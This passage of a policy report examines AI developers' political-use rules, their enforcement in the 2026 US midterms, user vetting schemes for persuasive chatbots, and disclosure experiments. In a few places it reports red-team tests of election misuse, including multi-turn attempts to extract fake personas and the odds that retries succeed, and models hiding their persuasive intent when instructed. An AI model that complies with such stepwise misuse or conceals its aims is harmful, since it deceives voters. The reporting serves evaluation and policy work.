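The requirement of severe harm protects honest users more, since a health agency's vaccine chatbot is unlikely to cause any. But the threshold applies to the underlying model, which could serve both the agency and a propagandist. If the model reached the threshold, the effect on the agency would depend on which safeguards DeepMind chose. Monitoring and identity checks would leave the chatbot as persuasive as before, while training the model not to argue for a position would make the chatbot less persuasive.

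A more precise test would measure what a model will do for a dishonest operator. Researchers could instruct it to argue for claims known to be true or false, as they did in the conspiracy experiments. The limit would apply only to how far it moves people towards the false claims. GPT-5.2 would probably pass, because it usually argued against conspiracy theories even when told to promote them. A developer could then improve a model's debunking without bringing it closer to the limit.

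Such a limit, like a truth constraint, would suit topics such as chemtrails and vaccine myths but not most election campaigns, where the facts or values are in dispute. For those campaigns, a developer has to rely on rules about who may use the model for politics and how.

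## What have developers' political-use policies done?

Developers have enforced their political-use rules by blocking some campaign requests and closing the accounts of some covert propagandists, but the rules did not keep persuasive chatbots out of the American midterm elections of November 2026. OpenAI bans mass campaigning with its models, even if the message is honest. Anthropic once banned nearly all campaigning and now mainly bans deception. Campaigns still used AI to write to voters, and they rarely said which company's model they used.

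### OpenAI bans campaigning at scale

During the midterms, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited political campaigning, lobbying, election interference and "demobilization", which means discouraging people from voting. The same list covers fraud, spam and impersonation, so it puts an honest mass email for a candidate alongside a scam. (OpenAI issued a new version of these policies on 20 November 2026, after the vote.)

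OpenAI's help page *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as producing or distributing "scaled" messages that directly or implicitly advocate for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure.

A candidate can use ChatGPT to draft a speech, since a person will deliver it. Campaign staff can also use it to think up slogans, write internal memos, summarise polls and analyse data. They can't use it to mass-produce texts, emails or social media posts, to decide which voter should receive which message, or to run a chatbot that talks to voters. Individualised messages aren't allowed even if a person checks them before they go out. The limits apply to every user, including a volunteer with no link to an official campaign.

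OpenAI says the limits give the public, civil society and governments more time to adapt to AI. That is an argument for a temporary ban, but the company has set no end date.

This rule is easier to apply to disputed questions than a requirement that claims be true. OpenAI only has to decide whether someone is mass-producing messages for a candidate, not whether a claim about immigration is true. But the rule denies the tool to honest campaigners as well as dishonest ones.

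OpenAI also refuses to run political adverts on its own platform, according to its *Election information and safeguards in 2026*. This may matter more than the limits on campaigns, because ChatGPT already has a large audience and a campaign's chatbot has to find one.

### Anthropic now allows honest campaigning

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024) went further than OpenAI's rule. It barred users from using Claude to promote any political candidate, party, issue or position, ask for votes or donations, or lobby officials. The ban applied at any scale so, read literally, it prohibited a tenant from asking Claude for help with a letter urging a state legislator to support rent control.

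Anthropic's *U.S. elections readiness* (2024) describes how the company enforced that ban. It used automated detection with human review, modified prompts on its own website, audited business customers' uses, and suspended accounts in some extreme cases. It also worked with Amazon and Google, whose cloud services offer Claude.

Anthropic narrowed the ban from 15 September 2025. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) says users had complained that the ban also limited policy research, civic education and political writing. The company still saw AI's influence on elections as a serious risk, but it now prohibited only uses that were deceptive, disrupted democratic processes, or involved voter and campaign targeting.

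According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, the ban on targeting is also gone from the current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026, nine days after the midterms. Dropping the ban probably won't make individual messages much more persuasive, since personal information added only 0.4 points in the British experiments. The change could still help a campaign decide whom to contact.

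The current policy has a new section on deceptive campaigns, which forbids fake personas, hidden sponsorship and networks of websites falsely presented as independent of one another. Users also may not plant misleading sources for search engines and AI systems to draw on, or build and sell tools for deceptive campaigns. Users may send voters automated messages if they don't hide that an AI is behind them. A campaign could therefore use Claude for the kind of text conversation that OpenAI forbids, if it was open about the AI and told the truth.

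Google and Meta have also focused on deception. Google's prohibited-use policy of December 2024 forbade misleading claims about democratic processes. The licence for Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, forbade disinformation and passing off the model's output as human. Neither document banned campaigning as such. Meta can't see what a downloaded model writes, so it depends on users to obey the licence or on outsiders to report violations.

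### How the rules apply to four cases

The table applies the political rules to four chatbots. The answers are readings of the published wording, not decisions by the companies.

| Chatbot | OpenAI, during the midterms | Anthropic, 2024 | Anthropic, since 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A health agency encourages parents to vaccinate | Allowed | Allowed, unless vaccination counts as a political issue | Allowed if accurate and open about being an AI |
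| A group asks voters to back a ballot measure requiring vaccines at school | Banned | Banned | Allowed on the same conditions |
| An election office corrects false claims of fraud | Allowed, unless it implies support for a candidate | Allowed | Allowed on the same conditions |
| A government promotes its own tax reform | Allowed, unless it implies support for a party or candidate | Banned | Allowed on the same conditions |

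OpenAI's rule can forbid an argument about vaccine safety once the subject is on the ballot. If a vaccine mandate were put to a vote, a health agency that had run a vaccine chatbot for years might have to check whether the chatbot's answers implied support for the mandate. The ban would apply equally to the mandate's opponents, but an opponent willing to break the rule could carry on with an open-weight model, which a public agency might hesitate to do.

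Whether a chatbot that corrects election falsehoods breaks the rule depends on who runs it and who repeated the falsehood. An election office can stay neutral while explaining how officials count postal ballots. But if one candidate's main message is that the count was rigged, the same explanation could look like implied opposition to that candidate. A party that ran the chatbot would almost certainly break the rule.

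The tax example shows a gap in OpenAI's definition. A government that praises its own reform between elections may gain votes without openly supporting a candidate, party or ballot measure. A challenger who asks people to vote against that government is clearly campaigning, so the rule could restrict challengers more than incumbents, who already have the larger audience.

Anthropic's old rule would have covered the incumbent, but both its 2024 policy and its current one allow it to agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate. The public then has to trust the company's judgement about a customer with unusual power over it.

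Anthropic's medical rules may restrict a vaccination drive more than its political rules. A qualified person must review an AI's treatment recommendation before it reaches an individual, but general information is exempt. A chatbot could therefore explain the risks of the HPV vaccine to parents directly, but one that urged a particular parent to vaccinate a particular child might need a nurse to approve its messages. This would favour chatbots that answer questions, which have had better results on vaccination so far.

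### Rules for the model itself

A usage policy sets rules for customers. It would not stop OpenAI or Anthropic from slanting its own assistant, by choice or under government pressure. The documents that specify how a model should behave come closer to addressing that danger.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) cites the principle in Claude's constitution that Claude should treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour. The company rewards balanced answers during training and repeats the instruction in the system prompt on its website. Before each launch, it tests the model with prompts from across the political spectrum. A model that wrote at length for one side and only a sentence for the other would score badly. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

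Under Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, Claude should not help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The early 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec allowed models to write general political persuasion, but not messages that exploit the characteristics of a particular person or demographic group.

These documents are a weak check on the companies, because each company writes its own, trains its model to follow it and grades the result. They might do more to stop an employee who secretly told the model to favour one side, if the model had learned to resist such an instruction. But models in the persuasion experiments almost always argued the side they were given, so there is little reason to expect them to resist.

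Anthropic has published the method and data for its test of political balance, so outsiders can check that part of its work. It is also working with three outside organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression and politics.

### Anthropic's tests of election misuse

Anthropic also tested whether its models follow its election rules. It wrote 300 harmful requests, such as attempts to produce election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign material. A model had to refuse the harmful requests and help with the legitimate ones. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time.

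The legitimate requests are valuable in this test because a model that refused everything political would fail half of it. The models apparently distinguished harmful from legitimate requests almost perfectly. But a planned influence operation seldom begins with a plainly harmful request.

Anthropic tested its models in simulated conversations where the supposed user worked step by step towards fake personas, invented content or deceptive ways of amplifying a message. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90% of the time.

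Those scores are less reassuring because a real operator can try again after failing. If 6% of attempts on Opus 4.7 succeeded and attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 46% chance of succeeding at least once. With a 10% success rate, the chance would be 65%. But repeated attempts might also alert the company, which has additional monitoring on its released models that was not part of the tests.

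Before launching Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, Anthropic introduced a third test, which asked whether a model could plan and run an influence operation from start to finish without human prompting. With their training and safeguards in place, the latest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure capability, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half the tasks, and the company says both would still need substantial human direction.

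In this test, refusals kept the models from doing work they could partly do. That protection lasts only while models this capable run solely on their developers' servers.

The results also apply only to elections. Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, readily promoted conspiracy theories in a study by Costello and colleagues, although Anthropic's policy forbids spreading deceptive information about events. A policy rule restrains a model only if the company also trains the model to follow it or monitors for breaches.

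### How well does OpenAI enforce its ban?

In January 2024, OpenAI enforced its campaigning ban against a start-up called Delphi. Delphi had built Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, for a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited sums supporting a candidate. The ban stopped Dean.Bot from using OpenAI's model, but *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action* reports that the super PAC then planned to try again with an open-source model.

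Campaigns that quietly use ChatGPT to write emails are harder to catch than Dean.Bot, which was public and bore the candidate's name. The Washington Post examined this kind of use in 2026, and Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) quotes its findings. In July and August, reporters asked ChatGPT for fundraising texts aimed at mothers on behalf of a female veteran running for office, and it wrote several. When they repeated the request in early September, it refused to target a demographic group but offered general fundraising language.

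ChatGPT was also inconsistent within a single day. It wrote an email asking for donations to a named candidate, then refused the same request.

OpenAI's ban on campaign messages at scale is hard to enforce partly because a request for one email doesn't show whether ten people or a million will receive it. The model may therefore turn away a volunteer writing to a few friends, or help with a mass mailing. OpenAI could judge scale better from an account's activity, such as requests for thousands of versions of the same message, but it would still miss a campaign that generated one good email and sent it to everyone.

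The Post also found in campaign finance records that 39 congressional candidates and about 30 parties and political action committees had paid for an OpenAI subscription. The Republican National Committee spent the most, at roughly $9,700. Subscribing breaks no rule, since staff can use the subscription for speeches and research, but two candidates reported in their filings that they had used theirs for advertising. Consultants told the Post that more campaigns use AI to write to voters than the records show.

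Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, said people were mostly using AI to write emails, advertising copy and scripts. He also said OpenAI's rules can seem arbitrary, since staff may use ChatGPT to work out a position on preschool education but not to write a post promoting it. His complaint is reasonable if the rules are meant to prevent deception, since the post could be honest, but weaker if they are meant to limit how many persuasive messages reach voters.

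Much of the industry's AI use needs no exemption. A survey by the American Association of Political Consultants, also cited by the Post, found that 57% of consultants used AI every day, up from 34% a year earlier, mainly for internal tasks. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) describes Republicans using software that simulates groups of voters, so that campaigns can poll the simulated voters or test adverts on them. AI may make a campaign more persuasive this way without writing any messages to voters, and a ban on scaled messages wouldn't cover this use.

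OpenAI increased its monitoring shortly before the midterms. Parks (2026), in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races*, reports that the company was watching for uses that broke its terms and for models acting on their own in harmful ways. There are few independent checks of whether models follow political-use rules. States United's *Intelligence Gaps* tested AI tools during the same election cycle, but it examined whether they gave voters accurate information and directed them to official websites.

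### Covert operations that OpenAI banned

OpenAI regularly reports on influence operations it has removed from ChatGPT. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts based in Israel. The institute's website contained copied and misattributed academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. The operators worked hard to hide their location, but they appear to have reached only small audiences.

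In October, OpenAI announced bans on further Russian and Iranian operations that had used ChatGPT to spread geopolitical messages around the world, as Zimmermann reports in *OpenAI bans 'false front' influence operations in Russia and Iran* (2026). Russian operatives had also used ChatGPT to write updates for their bosses, according to Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*. This helped connect Russia to campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to it.

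Messages can be sent around the world without many people reading or believing them. The experiments on conversational persuasion are little help in judging how many people did. For example, OpenAI's investigation of the fake institute began with AI-generated social media posts, which can't answer a reader's objections as a chatbot can.

A ban makes such work less convenient, but it can't undo the effect of posts that people have already read. Operators can also open new accounts or switch to another model. OpenAI's reports would be more informative if they included how often banned groups returned and how long each had operated before the company noticed.

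The reports also can't show how many operations OpenAI missed. Outsiders sometimes find operations first by looking at social media instead of requests to a model. In *Digital Yard Signs*, Linvill and Warren (2024) identified at least 686 automated accounts on X that used language models to reply to real people about American elections. The accounts posed as conservatives and attacked Republican candidates in primaries and Democrats in general elections. Operations that developers catch may be less skilful than those they miss, so the fake institute's small audience doesn't show that AI propaganda usually fails.

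### Who supplied the midterm text bots?

Small specialist companies sold the chatbots that campaigns used to text voters. One of them, Convos, trains a virtual assistant on a candidate's biography, positions and past remarks. The campaign sends an opening message, and the assistant answers anyone who replies. It also reports the most common questions and frustrations to the campaign, according to KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates*.

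Convos had a large trial run in Wisconsin's April 2026 Supreme Court election. A group called Defend Our Courts hired it to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that the bot texted 1.1 million people whom the group had identified as undecided, and that more than 10,000 replied. Taylor won easily, so the bot is very unlikely to have decided the result.

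Other suppliers included Vector Political and Akillion, whose platform lets customers run their own language models. NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* found the suppliers' clients reluctant to speak publicly, partly to protect their methods and partly because they didn't know how voters would react. One client who did speak, Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, told CBS News that he was personally against AI but used the chatbots to help people feel heard.

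Outsiders can't easily tell whether these companies' bots complied with the rules, because public accounts of the bots don't name the underlying models. Tom Carroll, a founder of Convos, told Wisconsin Public Radio that his product differed from ChatGPT and Gemini because it relied only on the client's data. That describes the information the bot uses but doesn't identify the model that writes its replies. Carroll says Convos can reply in any language within 30 seconds, which a system could hardly learn to do from one candidate's website, so it almost certainly uses a general language model.

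If that model came from OpenAI, the Wisconsin bot broke the company's rules, which prohibit both voter-facing chatbots and automated campaign texts. If the model was Claude, it is less clear whether the bot broke Anthropic's rules. The opening message said it came from a virtual assistant, which met Anthropic's openness requirement. But Anthropic barred voter targeting at the time, and choosing undecided voters may have counted as targeting. Anthropic's policy in force since 12 November would probably allow the same campaign.

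If the midterm bots ran on an open-weight model, their operators had only its licence to worry about. The most important missing fact about the bots is therefore which model they used. Election authorities could get this information by requiring campaigns to name the model in their spending reports, as they already name the companies they pay.

Convos also leaves part of the compliance to its clients. It encourages them to disclose the AI in the first message, according to Campaigns & Elections' *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*. Anthropic requires such disclosure, so a bot running on Claude could breach Anthropic's policy if a client ignored the advice.

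### Did the rules hold campaigns back?

Persuasive chatbots were a small part of the midterms. Convos hoped to work with more than 100 campaigns in 2026 and had reached about half that number by July, in a year with thousands of federal, state and local races. Developers' rules may have discouraged campaigns, or campaigns may have decided that the bots weren't worth using.

Campaigns' use of other kinds of AI suggests that the rules weren't the main obstacle to using chatbots. Campaigns used ChatGPT for emails and adverts despite OpenAI's ban, apparently because it saved time and money. *As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that AI-generated adverts were widespread by September, although nobody knew whether they would turn out voters. Campaigns that broke or avoided the rules for emails would probably have done the same for chatbots if they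 had expected to gain many votes.

There were good reasons to expect few campaign chatbots, since only about one person in a hundred replied in Wisconsin. A chatbot can also embarrass a candidate because, unlike a draft email, its answers go out without anyone reading them first. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which organises for progressive causes, told NPR that people can lead chatbots to say "some pretty horrific things", which would then appear in the candidate's voice.

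However, a campaign can hide an AI-written email much more easily than a public chatbot. OpenAI caught Dean.Bot within weeks of adopting its election policy. A supplier that built its business on an OpenAI model would risk losing its product mid-campaign, so the ban may have deterred chatbots even though it failed to deter emails. It may also have pushed suppliers towards weaker models, which would have made the bots less persuasive. In that case, the rules partly caused the poor returns.

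One way to separate these explanations is to compare campaigns' use of Claude and ChatGPT after September 2025, when Anthropic lifted most of its ban and OpenAI kept its own. If the rules had been holding campaigns back, their use of Claude should have grown faster from then on. Spending reports give only a rough idea of use. For example, the Dallas Express' *Chatbots, Deepfakes, and Super PACs* found that a pro-gambling group in Texas had paid Anthropic $2,614, but a payment doesn't show what the group asked Claude to write. Anthropic could publish the number of political messages its customers generated before and after the change without naming the customers.

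Another useful comparison would be with groups outside OpenAI's definition of campaigning, such as charities trying to change public opinion on an issue with no vote pending. If these groups also made little use of persuasive chatbots, weak returns would be the more likely explanation. If they used them heavily, the ban on campaigning would look more important.

To measure the returns from chatbots directly, a campaign could randomly assign half the voters on its list to get texts from a chatbot and the other half to get ordinary texts, then check public records to see who voted. It would also need a survey, because those records don't show whom people voted for. If chatbots won more votes for the same money and campaigns still avoided them, the reason would have to be rules or fear of embarrassment.

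On present evidence, weak returns probably explain more than developers' rules do. But the visible campaigns may not be representative. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* notes that Donald Trump's 2016 campaign seemed far behind in its use of data, and the public learned only later how heavily it had relied on digital advertising and the firm Cambridge Analytica. The most effective uses of AI in 2026 may likewise not become public until 2027 or later.

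## Would limiting access to approved users help?

Vetting users would do little to keep persuasive AI from propagandists, who can get most of the same capability from an ordinary account or a downloaded model. Vetting could do more to help a health agency that wants the public to trust its chatbot, provided that someone outside the agency checks what the chatbot tells people. OpenAI and Anthropic now let almost anyone use their models and try to catch those who break their rules on political use, whereas vetting would check people before they got access.

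*Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers, which would require three kinds of tools: identity checks, controls on what the model will do for each user, and monitoring.

A developer could apply the same tools to persuasion by training a model specially to persuade, keeping it off general release and offering it only to vetted organisations. Or it could approve a single-purpose product, such as a chatbot that discusses one vaccine, draws on a fixed set of sources and follows instructions its operator can't change alone. *Japanese AI Agent System on Human Papillomavirus Vaccination* (2026) is about a system for one vaccine, and the chatbot in the Chinese schools also had a narrow subject and a checked database.

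### How developers vet security and biology researchers

Developers already vet some users. In April 2025, IT Brew (2025) reported on OpenAI's ID checks for organisations that connect their own software to its models. An analyst pointed out that the checks verified the organisation but not each person using the model.

OpenAI went further in February 2026 with Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme for people who defend computer systems. It began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for users who could prove more about their work (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*). Individuals show a government ID, and since September 2026 they have also had to log in with a passkey stored on a physical device (Biometric Update, *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*). When an organisation applies, OpenAI makes its application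 answers part of the contract.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can join only the lowest, which covers defensive work. The middle tier is for organisations that attack systems with permission to find their weaknesses, and each can have up to 75 users. An in-house team must provide evidence such as security certifications, published research or a redacted test report. The top tier covers tests on systems such as power grids and allows up to 25 users, and the US government takes part in reviewing every application. Anthropic generally requires participants to let it retain their data to look for misuse. It bans election interference in every tier.

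OpenAI has kept one of its biology models, GPT-Rosalind, off general release. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that access is for organisations that work to improve human health, do legitimate research and have strong security. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes a separate tier that lets vetted organisations use the company's main models for biology after explaining who they are and what they plan to do.

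These programmes exist partly because safeguards hinder honest experts. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers. Vetting gives those researchers access that other users can't get.

### Why persuasion is harder to restrict

Ordinary users already have access to persuasive models, and special training would make those models only slightly more persuasive. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) tested how well five leading models could steer shoppers towards sponsored products, and found no significant differences between them. Limiting a persuasion-trained model to approved users would therefore withhold little from everyone else. For the limit to matter, developers would first have to stop their ordinary models from arguing for a position, which would also affect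 students, writers and people preparing for debates.

The evidence that Anthropic requests from security testers also has no good equivalent in persuasion.

| What Anthropic asks of some security testers | Nearest equivalent for a persuasive chatbot |
|---|---|
| Recognised certifications, or credit for finding a software flaw | None that separates honest persuaders from dishonest ones |
| Permission in advance from someone with authority over the system | Consent from each person the chatbot talks to |
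| For work on behalf of clients, staff review before the client sees the result | Staff review of every reply, which would make live conversation very slow |

Teachers, charities, clergy, advertisers and politicians all persuade people as part of their work, but they share no professional body that could vet them. A qualification would show that someone is skilled at persuasion, but not what they would use the tool for. An advertising agency, for example, could promote a vaccine one month and a gambling site the next.

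Consent is a bigger difference. A bank can authorise an attack on its own computers, but a health ministry can't consent on a parent's behalf to an attempt to change that parent's mind. Vetting the ministry doesn't provide the parent's consent, so a scheme would still need to tell parents what the chatbot was for.

### A health ministry asks for a vaccination chatbot

Suppose a health ministry asks a developer for a chatbot to talk with parents about the HPV vaccine. Reviewers could easily confirm that the request came from the ministry, but they would also need to know what the chatbot would do. The application would therefore name the vaccine, the audience, the sources and an end date, and include the full system prompt. Reviewers would check the prompt for instructions to hide the chatbot's purpose, press parents who want to stop, or praise the government. Doctors from outside the ministry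 would check that the sources covered known side effects as well as benefits.

The developer or an independent host would hold the approved prompt and database so that the ministry could not rewrite the prompt after approval. Ministry staff could propose changes, but an outside reviewer would have to approve them before they took effect. The host would publish a record of every change, with its date and the person responsible.

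Logging the conversations raises a privacy problem that the cybersecurity programmes mostly avoid, because a security firm's logs largely concern its own work, while these would contain parents' questions about their children's health. If the ministry could see names, it would have a list of citizens who distrust it. The host could remove names and phone numbers, give the ministry only totals, let auditors read a sample, and delete the rest after a fixed time.

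Auditors could also test the chatbot by posing as parents. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) tested six AI systems in a similar way, using scripted users with five attitudes to vaccines, from strongly sceptical to strongly accepting. Another AI scored the 5,400 answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the scientific consensus). When the user expressed no view, GPT averaged 9.8 and Grok 7.0. Grok's answers shifted towards the view the user expressed, while Claude's did not shift at all. All the scores came from one AI judge, so a ministry's auditors would want people to check a sample of them.

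For this chatbot, the scripted parents would also raise politics. If the chatbot defended the government in 1% of conversations, 300 random test conversations would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. The tests could still miss a bias that appeared only in one district before an election, unless some scripted parents claimed to live there.

A topic limit would stop the chatbot from discussing taxes or the prime minister, but it wouldn't settle how to answer a parent who asks why the local clinic ran out of doses. That question is about the vaccine, and an honest answer might embarrass the minister. The database could include reports from the country's audit office, and if the database had no answer, the chatbot could say so and link to an outside source. Auditors could ask the same question in friendly and hostile wording to see whether the chatbot made excuses for the ministry.

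If auditors found a problem, shutting down the service would also cut off parents with urgent questions. The host could instead restore the last approved version and publicly explain what had gone wrong.

The ministry could still open an ordinary account and build a second chatbot to defend the government's record. OpenAI's and Anthropic's political rules both leave room for that. The scheme would protect the vaccination chatbot from political misuse, but it wouldn't stop the government from using AI for persuasion in other ways.

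### When an official source changes its position

The ministry's chatbot would be only as reliable as its sources. On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced its web page on autism and vaccines. The old page said that studies showed no link, according to CIDRAP's *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy*. The new page called "vaccines do not cause autism" "not an evidence-based claim". Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, said he had personally ordered the change, according to KFF Health News' *What To Know About the CDC’s Baseless New Guidance on Autism*. The head of a group of current and former health officials said that nobody had consulted the CDC's developmental disability staff.

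The CDC gives its reasons on the page itself, *Autism and Vaccines*. It cites the Data Quality Act, which requires federal agencies to ensure the quality and objectivity of the information they publish. It argues that studies have not ruled out a link to autism for the vaccines given in a child's first year, and that officials made the earlier statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. It also says the research on the MMR vaccine is observational and can't prove causation. The health department told CBS News that public health agencies had ignored or dismissed some research on possible biological mechanisms.

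Researchers have repeatedly tested the main vaccines and ingredients suspected of causing autism, including the MMR vaccine, a mercury-based preservative and aluminium, without finding a link. The CDC is right that they have not tested every infant vaccine separately, but no study could prove that a vaccine never causes autism. *Revised CDC Website About Autism and Vaccines Is Not Evidence-Based* (2025), from FactCheck.org, quotes the American Academy of Pediatrics' count of more than 40 high-quality studies covering over 5.6 million people. It also explains that the main finding of a Danish study of 1.2 million children was that aluminium in vaccines was not associated with autism, but the CDC picked two unfavourable results from the study's supplement.

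Much of the new page is therefore paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. A chatbot that quoted it could pass a check of individual claims, because several of the quotations from older scientific reviews are accurate. A chatbot that automatically retrieved text from the CDC's website could also have changed its answer overnight, without anyone changing its prompt. Disability Scoop's *CDC Revises Autism-Vaccine Stance, Alarming Experts* (2025) reported that other pages from the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration still said studies showed no link, so the answer might have depended on which page the chatbot retrieved.

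The CDC edited the page again in July 2026. It had kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism", with a footnote attributing this to an agreement with Senator Bill Cassidy. The edit replaced that footnote with a statement that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* describes the edit as an olive branch to Cassidy, who then supported the president's nominee to lead the agency. The CDC still cited a hepatitis B vaccine study that the study's publisher had retracted in May.

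The ministry's host could protect its chatbot from such changes by storing dated copies of its sources, asking outside doctors to approve each update, and comparing guidance from several medical bodies. Brown (2026) reports in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump’s CDC on Vaccine Guidance* that many American paediatricians no longer feel able to send families to the CDC, and that some are writing their own guidance. But stored copies can go out of date. Parents would need to hear about a newly discovered side effect within hours, so the host would need a faster procedure for safety warnings, with a full review afterwards.

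### The most powerful applicants may find approval easiest

Governments and large institutions can prove their identity, pay for security and point to a public purpose. OpenAI has named US Bank and the security company Zscaler among the participants in its cybersecurity programme, and it gave American and British government institutes access to a model for testing. It also offered US federal agencies early access to GPT-Rosalind (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*). Early access makes sense for pandemic defence, which is largely a government's job. But a government that wants to persuade the public may have its own hold on power at stake. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect persuasive chatbots to appeal to governments trying to build support.

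Application requirements also favour established organisations. Anthropic asks small security firms without recognised credentials for at least a year of business registration and two certified testers, among other evidence. A similar rule for persuasion would exclude a protest movement or patients' group formed last month. If a government helped review applications, as the US government does for Anthropic's top tier, it could also delay its critics' applications. The developer could use its own model without anyone's approval. Exclusive access would be especially dangerous if it belonged to a small group planning the kind of coup that the Forethought report describes.

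An independent body could decide instead, with members from medical academies, the courts and opposition parties. Its independence would depend on who appointed them, because new appointees can change an expert panel's position. Kennedy, for example, chose the members of the committee that advises the CDC on vaccines. Fixed terms and a requirement for cross-party agreement would make such a shift harder, though a determined government could change the law.

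Rivals could also receive equal access, so that both campaigns in a referendum, for example, could use the same model on the same terms. For vaccines, equal access would mean giving a persuasive chatbot to groups that spread false claims, unless someone judged whose claims were accurate. Equal access also would not give rivals equal audiences, since a ministry may be able to contact every parent in the country.

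Public records would make abuse easier to notice. FactCheck.org could show readers the old and new CDC pages side by side, whereas a chatbot's private answers leave no public copy. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* suggests independent audits of system prompts, after finding that models could hide their persuasive intent when instructed to. But publicity may not stop a government willing to act openly. Critics objected to the CDC's page immediately, but its main claim was still there after the July edit.

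The most promising reply is to restrict topics instead of users. Anyone could run a chatbot that used approved sources to answer questions about a vaccine, but nobody, including the ministry, could get approval for one that promoted a party or government. Small organisations would not have to prove their importance, and a government would gain no special right to persuade. This rule would also exclude honest political campaigns, and it would not have helped with the CDC's page, where the misleading claims were about vaccines. The sources would still need outside control.

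### What open-weight models do to the scheme

People who download a model can use it without applying for approval. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes keeping small teaching models open and offering more capable ones through hosted access or downloads that require registration. This approach fits persuasion poorly because even the small Llama-3.1-8B can persuade people well with the help of a reward model. It could work for a capability found only in the largest models.

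HelpMum, a Nigerian health organisation, built its vaccination chatbot on the same small model, using material from sources including the World Health Organization and UNICEF, according to *Evaluating Fine-Tuned and Base Language Models in Maternal and Vaccination Healthcare* (2026). If developers required approval to use future small models, groups like HelpMum would have to apply, while propagandists could keep using their existing copies of this one.

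Researchers also train models specifically to persuade. *ToMAP* (2025) describes a plan to release its models with guidelines discouraging misuse. Like Meta's licence terms, these guidelines depend on users obeying them.

Approval could still help parents identify a chatbot that independent doctors had checked. But a propagandist could exploit parents' trust in health institutions by copying a ministry's name and logo. The ministry would need to publish the address of its real chatbot, and clinics could give parents the link.

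## Does it help to tell people that an AI is trying to persuade them?

Telling people that a chatbot is trying to change their minds can halve its effect on their political opinions. Telling them only that it is an AI makes almost no difference, because they usually know already. European law now requires companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI, but not the aim it has been given.

### Two notices on the same chatbot

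Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested both kinds of notice on 1,500 British adults in July 2026, a few days before the EU's rule took effect. Participants gave their opinion on one of 60 policy issues, exchanged a few messages with GPT-5.6, and gave their opinion again. The researchers presented the chatbot as outreach from a campaign for the policy. They gave it the factual prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. That prompt also told the model to keep its goal secret.

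One group saw no notice. A second group saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge and a statement that the chatbot was not a person, and a banner repeated this throughout the chat. A third group saw a longer card, which added that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion and not to admit this. The card also named the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted part of the prompt word for word. A banner during the chat repeated that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion.

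Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no notice, 13.1 with the AI label and 6.3 with the longer card. Inattention doesn't explain why the label failed, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it. But 98% of the people who saw no notice also knew they had talked to an AI, and 29.5% of them remembered a label they hadn't been shown. The longer card reduced the estimated effect on all 60 issues. About a fifth of those who saw the card could not recall its message about the chatbot's aim, so a notice that everyone took in might do slightly more.

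### Why people resist

Psychologists use the term "persuasion knowledge" for what people know about how others try to influence them. The theory is that once people recognise an attempt to persuade them, they start looking for flaws in the argument. People who saw the longer card did report arguing back more in their heads, and they rated the chatbot as colder and more manipulative, but they were not significantly angrier.

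The researchers asked about arguing back after people had given their final opinion, so some may have reported it because they hadn't changed their minds. The chats are better evidence. Of the people who saw the longer card, 15.5% wrote a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", compared with 7.1% of those who saw no notice. The longer-card group also sent slightly more messages, so leaving early doesn't explain why the chatbot lost its effect.

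A warning may work without revealing the chatbot's particular aim. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) gave some of their 3,208 American participants a short, general warning before a political conversation that people can prompt AI models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by about 48%.

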